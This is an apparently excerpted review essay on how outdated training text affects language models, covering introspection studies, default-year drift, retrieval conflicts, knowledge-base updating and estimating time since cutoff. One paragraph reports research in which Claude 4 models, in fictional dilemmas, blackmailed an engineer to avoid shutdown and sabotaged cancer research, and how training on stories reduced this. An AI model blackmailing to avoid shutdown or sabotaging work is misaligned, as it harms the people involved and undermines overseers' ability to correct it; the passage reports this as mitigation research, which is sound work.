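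A developer who wants an assistant unlike earlier AI systems can't rely on existing text to describe it. Anthropic addresses this in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have and is used in training. Anthropic describes Claude there as "distinct from all prior conceptions of AI" found in its training data, and says it is not the robot of science fiction, a digital human or a simple chat assistant.

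The passage also nearly makes the argument about outdated text when it says that the training data is in some ways "unlikely to reflect the kind of entity each new Claude model is". Its reasons for treating Claude as new are mostly about how Claude exists. Claude can lack persistent memory, can run as multiple instances at once, and knows that earlier Claude models exist. The constitution doesn't argue that old text understates what Claude can do, and it gives no evidence about how much such text influences Claude's self-reports.

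Treating Claude's agreement as confirmation would be circular. If a model trained on the constitution says it's a new kind of entity, that training explains the statement, just as the example dialogues explain OLMo 2's denials. The same goes for expressions of uncertainty. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has moral status, and Šekrst points out that an assistant that hedges about consciousness may be following its training as closely as one that denies being conscious. The constitution also leaves open whether Claude's introspective reports are accurate.

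Anthropic has also tested the effect of training on such material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their explanation is that nearly all the safety dialogues were ordinary chats, so in a story about an AI with access to email, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems act.

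They found some support for this in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI characters, followed by a general set of chats. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar dilemmas. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

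The stories may have worked by changing the model's idea of AI, or by giving it more examples of good judgement in general. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. Curated dialogues worked at least as well as the stories. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the misbehaviour on their tests, even though users faced the dilemmas, not the AI.

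When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on the same facts about the constitution, presented either as documents or as chats, the documents led to better factual recall, but the results on open-ended questions were closer. They suggest this is because a model learns most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chats mainly how an assistant behaves.

After this training, a model also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Adding high-quality chats about Claude's values didn't eliminate the difference, which persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn the current description of itself without fully using it when it answers as itself. Similarly, a model can learn a newer fact and still answer with an older one, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether the competing self-description came from older text.

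### Whether a model can observe itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argue in *Looking Inward* that models can learn about themselves by *introspection* as well as from text. By their definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not.

Their experiment used questions such as "Suppose you were asked the following. What is the second character of your output?" To see whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, they did the following:

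1. They recorded how a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, actually answered thousands of prompts.
2. They fine-tuned that model to predict properties of its own answers, such as a character in the answer or whether a number was even.
3. They fine-tuned a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number and kinds of examples about the first model.
4. They tested both on new types of prompt, without letting them reason in writing.

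Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. Other pairs of models gave similar results. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further fine-tuning, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

Before the fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, but models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues note that a statement like "I am GPT-4o" probably isn't introspective, since the fact is likely to be in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Some models' confusion about their own names is consistent with this.

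Later researchers disagree about what the advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned and doesn't take it as proof that they are aware of their own processing. It cites work in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related objection, that two models trained on different data may simply differ in how easily they learn to predict the target.

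A newer test found no advantage. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each behaves. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. Reasoning models could have this advantage because they have seen their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had an advantage too. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed.

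Researchers can avoid the problem of comparing two models by changing one model's internal state. In *concept injection*, they add a direction that represents a concept to the model's hidden states, then check whether the model reports a change. Šekrst, who is otherwise sceptical of self-reports, accepts this as an example of a report that depends on an internal state. The best Claude models detected the injection about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms.

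Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether this is introspection. In the original design, a model that could detect only that something was unusual would still give the right answer whenever it detected an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its hidden states. Four open models often reported an injection in those trials too, even when their instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models from the original study, so those may do better.

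They also argue that Binder and colleagues' result doesn't require a model to represent its own states. A model asked for the second character of its answer could silently work out the answer and then read off the character. Working out the answer uses information that another model lacks, but it's the same computation the model would perform if asked the original question.

That kind of access could still help a model correct an outdated belief about what it can do. If a model was trained on claims that AI systems can't solve a certain puzzle, but it can work out the solution before answering, it has evidence against those claims. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured suggests models don't use such evidence very well. The access also wouldn't tell a model how it compares with systems released after its training cutoff, because that isn't a fact about its internal states.

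Questions about feelings and consciousness are even harder. Šekrst proposes that researchers identify the relevant state without relying on the model's reports, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same and see whether the report changes as expected. Concept injection comes close to this for simple concepts, because researchers know which concept they added. For feelings, researchers have no agreed way to identify the state without relying on the model's reports.

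## Ways to correct for outdated text

The remedy for an outdated answer depends on its cause. If a model never read that B replaced A as chancellor, someone has to supply that fact in the prompt or through further training, because rewording the question won't produce B's name. If the model has learned this but still ranks A above B, a date cue can reverse the ranking for one question, and fine-tuning can do so for many. If the model is wrong about today's date, a developer can state the date in the system prompt, but this only helps with answers the model already knows or can work out.

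### Moving a model's default year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to change which period's facts a model gives when a question has no date. To get questions whose answers change often, they used Wikipedia tables that have a column of dates. From a January 2024 copy of Wikipedia, they kept 17,932 tables with an entry for every year from 2010 to 2023. GPT-4 wrote questions about single columns, such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?", and the tables supplied each year's answer.

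The researchers dropped near-duplicates and any question with fewer than five different answers between 2000 and 2023, which left 20,148 questions. They checked 200 by hand and judged 185 correct. The training and test questions came from separate sets of Wikipedia pages.

The main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022. Its answers best matched those for 2019. Its F1 score was 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers, but 55.9 when each answer was scored against the year it matched best. The model had evidently learned many answers that were once right, but it usually gave one from the wrong year.

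Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt and with fine-tuning. The prompt contained five solved examples whose answers were right in the target year, plus the words "as of year 2022". For fine-tuning, they used 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and didn't mention the year. They picked questions the model already had some chance of getting right, because training on unfamiliar facts may teach a model to make things up.

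They also tried *adaptive* fine-tuning. For each training question, they started at 2022 and worked backwards to the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained the model to name that year before giving the answer.

| Version of Llama 2 | 2022 answers | 2021 answers | Best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
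| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning a model to give answers that were correct in 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%. The model doesn't seem to have learned the new answers from the training questions, since it improved no more on test questions that resembled them than on others. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't make its answers more current. The gain was largest on popular topics, where the model had probably learned the recent answer before fine-tuning but wasn't giving it.

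Post-training can also set the default year by accident. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Natural Questions, an older set of ordinary search questions, its answers shifted towards 2017. A model can also pick up the year from a few example answers. Five examples with 2022 answers and no stated year gave a score of 27.6, compared with 24.4 when the year was stated alongside examples whose answers never change.

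Fine-tuning the model to a particular year worked best for 2019. It also worked better for 2010 and 2015 than for 2022. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contains less about recent years, but they didn't examine the data.

The 2019 answers more likely benefited from the three extra years people had to mention and copy them than from staying true for longer. An answer that stays true for longer should gather more supporting text, but that can't explain much here because the questions have about 16 different answers over 21.5 years, so a typical answer lasted less than a year and a half.

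### When a document contradicts memory

Fine-tuning of this kind can't supply a fact from after the cutoff. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The prompt can then include a news article from this morning that identifies B as the officeholder, even if B took office long after training ended.

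Even with the passage in its prompt, the model may still answer from its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* tested this on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. A low figure doesn't always mean the models relied on the prompt, because some of the smaller ones had no memorised answer to give.

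Larger models relied on memory more. Of the 31 models, 17 also relied on it more when asked about countries that people write about often, which suggests that retrieval may be least effective where old text is most plentiful. But Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not show this pattern. It may have been trained on so much text that it learned even the obscure countries thoroughly. The measure of how often people write about each country may also be at fault, since it came from general word counts rather than the models' training data.

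The prompt's wording mattered more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of ... is" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 80. Post-training made the Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 points on average, but made the standard Ministral-3 assistants rely on it more, by 21.

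In every model, replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it raised the probability of the passage's answer, by a median of 19 points. So a developer who retrieves news should probably include the whole paragraph, not just the sentence with the name. Adding unrelated text is riskier. A paragraph about plant cells made some models follow the prompt more, but in one Ministral-3 model it lowered the share of answers taken from the prompt by 39 points.

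These statements were false, and a model should reject the claim that London is the capital of Poland. A report that a country has a new chancellor is far more believable, so the figures probably overstate how often models reject real news.

### When the stored documents go out of date

A retrieval system can have the same problem as pretraining data. If its collection holds ten articles that name A as chancellor and one that names B, a search may return mostly articles about A.

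Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, address this with a method called ERASE, which revises the collection whenever a document arrives. The collection consists of short factual statements, each with a record of when it was known to be true or false. For each new document, ERASE does the following:

1. It finds the stored statements most similar to the document.
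2. A language model decides whether the document supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it unaffected.
3. The language model rewrites contradicted statements where it can, and marks the others as false.
4. It extracts new statements from the document and adds them.

For example, after processing an article about Elizabeth II's death, ERASE should also correct a stored statement that she is Scotland's head of state, even if the article doesn't mention Scotland.

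To test this, the researchers collected 1,149 news articles about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024. They fed these to the system in date order and asked multiple-choice questions along the way. Every option was true at some point, so a wrong answer was usually one from the wrong period. They ran a similar test on invented conversations between people whose lives changed.

ERASE was 7 to 13 points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with one language model and 6 to 10 points more accurate with another. It did no better when a change had indirect consequences, such as when Bob mentions that he has left his job and the system has to infer that Jane is no longer his colleague.

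Li and colleagues didn't test ERASE on documents that arrive out of order. A website may republish an old article years later, and ERASE could then treat the copy as new information and list A as chancellor again.

### Writing new facts into the weights

A developer can instead continue training the model on new facts, so that it needs no documents. This is easier if the original training text included dates, according to Dhingra and colleagues. The main difficulty is that each round of training can make the model forget facts from earlier rounds.

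In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs, the training text for each fact was a single statement in two fixed formats. In others, it was 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen in the runs with the single statement, and 46% in the runs with varied examples.

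The varied examples might have helped because the model retained each fact better, or because learning from them disrupted less of what it already knew. To find out, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the training text for the first fact independently of the text for the later ones. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

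| First fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Nearly all the difference comes from the examples for the later facts. Varying those examples raised retention by about 38 points, while varying the examples for the first fact had no clear effect. A company that updates its model every month can therefore lose January's facts because of how it writes the examples for February's.

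In 54 cases, the model forgot a fact it had learned from repeated statements and failed every question about it, but typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact. As with parametric temporal conflicts, a model that answers wrongly may still have information about the right answer in its weights.

Even with the better method, the model lost more than half the answers after twenty facts, and far more than twenty facts about the world change each month. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt, though the grading was more generous. Retrieval looks like the better choice for facts that change often. However, the experiment used small models and mostly facts that contradict ordinary knowledge, which may be harder to retain than the name of a new chancellor.

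### How far behind a model is when people use it

Without retrieval or an update, a model can still allow for the time that has passed since its cutoff. If the system prompt states the date, the model only has to subtract its cutoff date from it. If it doesn't, the model has to estimate the gap from how long developers usually take to release a model and how long people then use it.

The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release varies. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* lists eight models released in 2026 with published cutoffs, and seven of them came out about two to six months after their cutoffs. Claude Opus 5 had one of the shortest delays, with a cutoff in May and a release on July 24. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a much longer one. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of February 19, 2026, almost 13 months later.

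Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives retirement dates, which show how long models stay in use. The Claude models retired in 2026 had been in service for about 12 to 25 months, counting from the dates in their names. Anthropic's 2026 models are too new for a final figure, but the company has generally promised to keep them for at least a year.

If people use a model evenly over U months, after a delay of d months, the average gap between the cutoff and the moment of use is

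gap = d + U / 2

| Case | Delay | Period of use | Average gap | Gap on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, retired after one year | 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Claude Fable 5, retired after one year | 4 months | 12 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Longest delay and longest use combined | 13 months | 25 months | 25 months | 38 months |

The dates for Claude Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, which lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release on June 9, 2026 and retirement no earlier than June 9, 2027. The last row is an upper limit that combines one company's delay with another's period of use. The averages may also be a little high, because many users switch to a newer model as soon as it comes out.

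A model can therefore reasonably assume that about ten months have passed since its training cutoff, and perhaps as many as two years. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the year after its cutoff, so the cutoff year was never the right answer to "What year is it?" If Claude Fable 5 is used for one year, "2026" is the right answer for 56% of that time and "2027" for the other 44%.

Models have reason to guess later still, because they tend to put their own cutoffs too early. Their knowledge of some subjects also ends before the official cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025. On those subjects, the model could have been 19 months behind at release.

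### Which beliefs should loosen

A ten-month gap matters a great deal for some beliefs and hardly at all for others. Suppose facts of a certain kind last T years on average and are equally likely to change at any time. The chance that one has changed after g years is

ν = 1 − e^(−g/T)

The next table applies this to a gap of ten months, using invented but plausible lifetimes. The last column gives the probability that a fact has changed once the model has read one page reporting the change. This assumes that such a page would certainly exist if the fact had changed, and that the model would have a 5% chance of finding a mistaken one if it hadn't.

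| Belief | Average lifetime | Chance of a change | After one page reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 500 years | 0.2% | 3% |
| A company's chief executive | 6 years | 13% | 75% |
| A football team's head coach | 2 years | 34% | 91% |
| An AI company's newest model | 3 months | 96% | over 99% |

If a document names a new coach for a team and a new capital for a country, a model should accept the new coach but barely change its belief about the capital, because coaches change far more often than capitals. The model will sometimes get capitals wrong if it always follows its documents, and it will name former coaches as current ones if it always relies on what it learned in training.

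Models can learn to weigh evidence in this way, at least in a toy world. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on nine million text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five, but in some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. If the rule has changed in 5% of games, the correct probability of a change is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. If the rule has changed in 30% of games, the probability is 68% after one failure. The trained models came within two percentage points of the correct probabilities on average.

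The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving puzzles. This made the models more decisive, usually in the right direction. But when the training games seldom showed a player switching to the hammer in time, the models never learned to do so within the original training budget and became even less likely to switch. If large models behave similarly, they could have trouble learning to reason about the gap. People seldom write as though their latest news were ten months old, so pretraining offers few examples for later training to reward.

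The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment, which is wrong for scheduled events. Argentina's men had been football's world champions since 2022, but Spain beat them in the 2026 final, as *Memory vs. Context?* mentions. A model with a January 2026 cutoff can know that the tournament was due that summer, but not who won. If its prompt gives a date in December 2026, it should conclude that the final has taken place and that Argentina may no longer hold the title.

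### Beliefs about AI, and the cost of correcting too much

Many beliefs about AI belong near the bottom of the table. Between Claude Fable 5's cutoff and December 2026, Anthropic released more than ten other Claude models. A claim that no AI system can do something may become false at any time, so after ten months a model should doubt the limits it has read about. It should keep believing the achievements it has read about, since those claims stay true.

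Many of these beliefs stay true if the model adds a date to them. "Frontier models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3" was out of date within eight months, but "frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026" will remain true. The model also doesn't need to become less confident in explanations of how training works or what GPT-3 could do.

A model's beliefs about itself need a different correction, because its weights don't change after release. If it underestimates itself because it read about older systems, the error was already present at release, and giving it documents about the new model corrects this better than having it allow for elapsed time. AI has probably improved since the cutoff, but that also gives a model no reason to rate its own abilities more highly. Barkan and colleagues found that models already overestimate their abilities.

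Pushing a model towards the present can introduce other errors. When Zhao and colleagues added only "as of year 2022" to Llama 2's prompt, its score for that year rose by 7 points, but its score against the best-fitting year fell from 55.9 to 52.8, apparently because more of its answers had never been right in any year. Adaptive fine-tuning avoided that loss by letting the model fall back on an older answer, but it scored about two points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the 2022 questions.

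Doubting everything equally is no better. Given the lifetimes in the table, a warning that a country's capital may have changed would be unnecessary 998 times out of 1,000, and users who see such warnings everywhere will probably stop reading them. A model that refuses to guess the year is also less useful than it could be, since it could honestly say "probably 2026, possibly 2027."

A model can expect that things have changed since its training without being able to tell what changed. In December 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 can reasonably infer that newer Claude models exist, but it can't get their names from its training. If it invents a plausible name, a program that uses that name will fail, as it would with the name of a retired model. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes a service that a program can query for a list of available models before choosing one.
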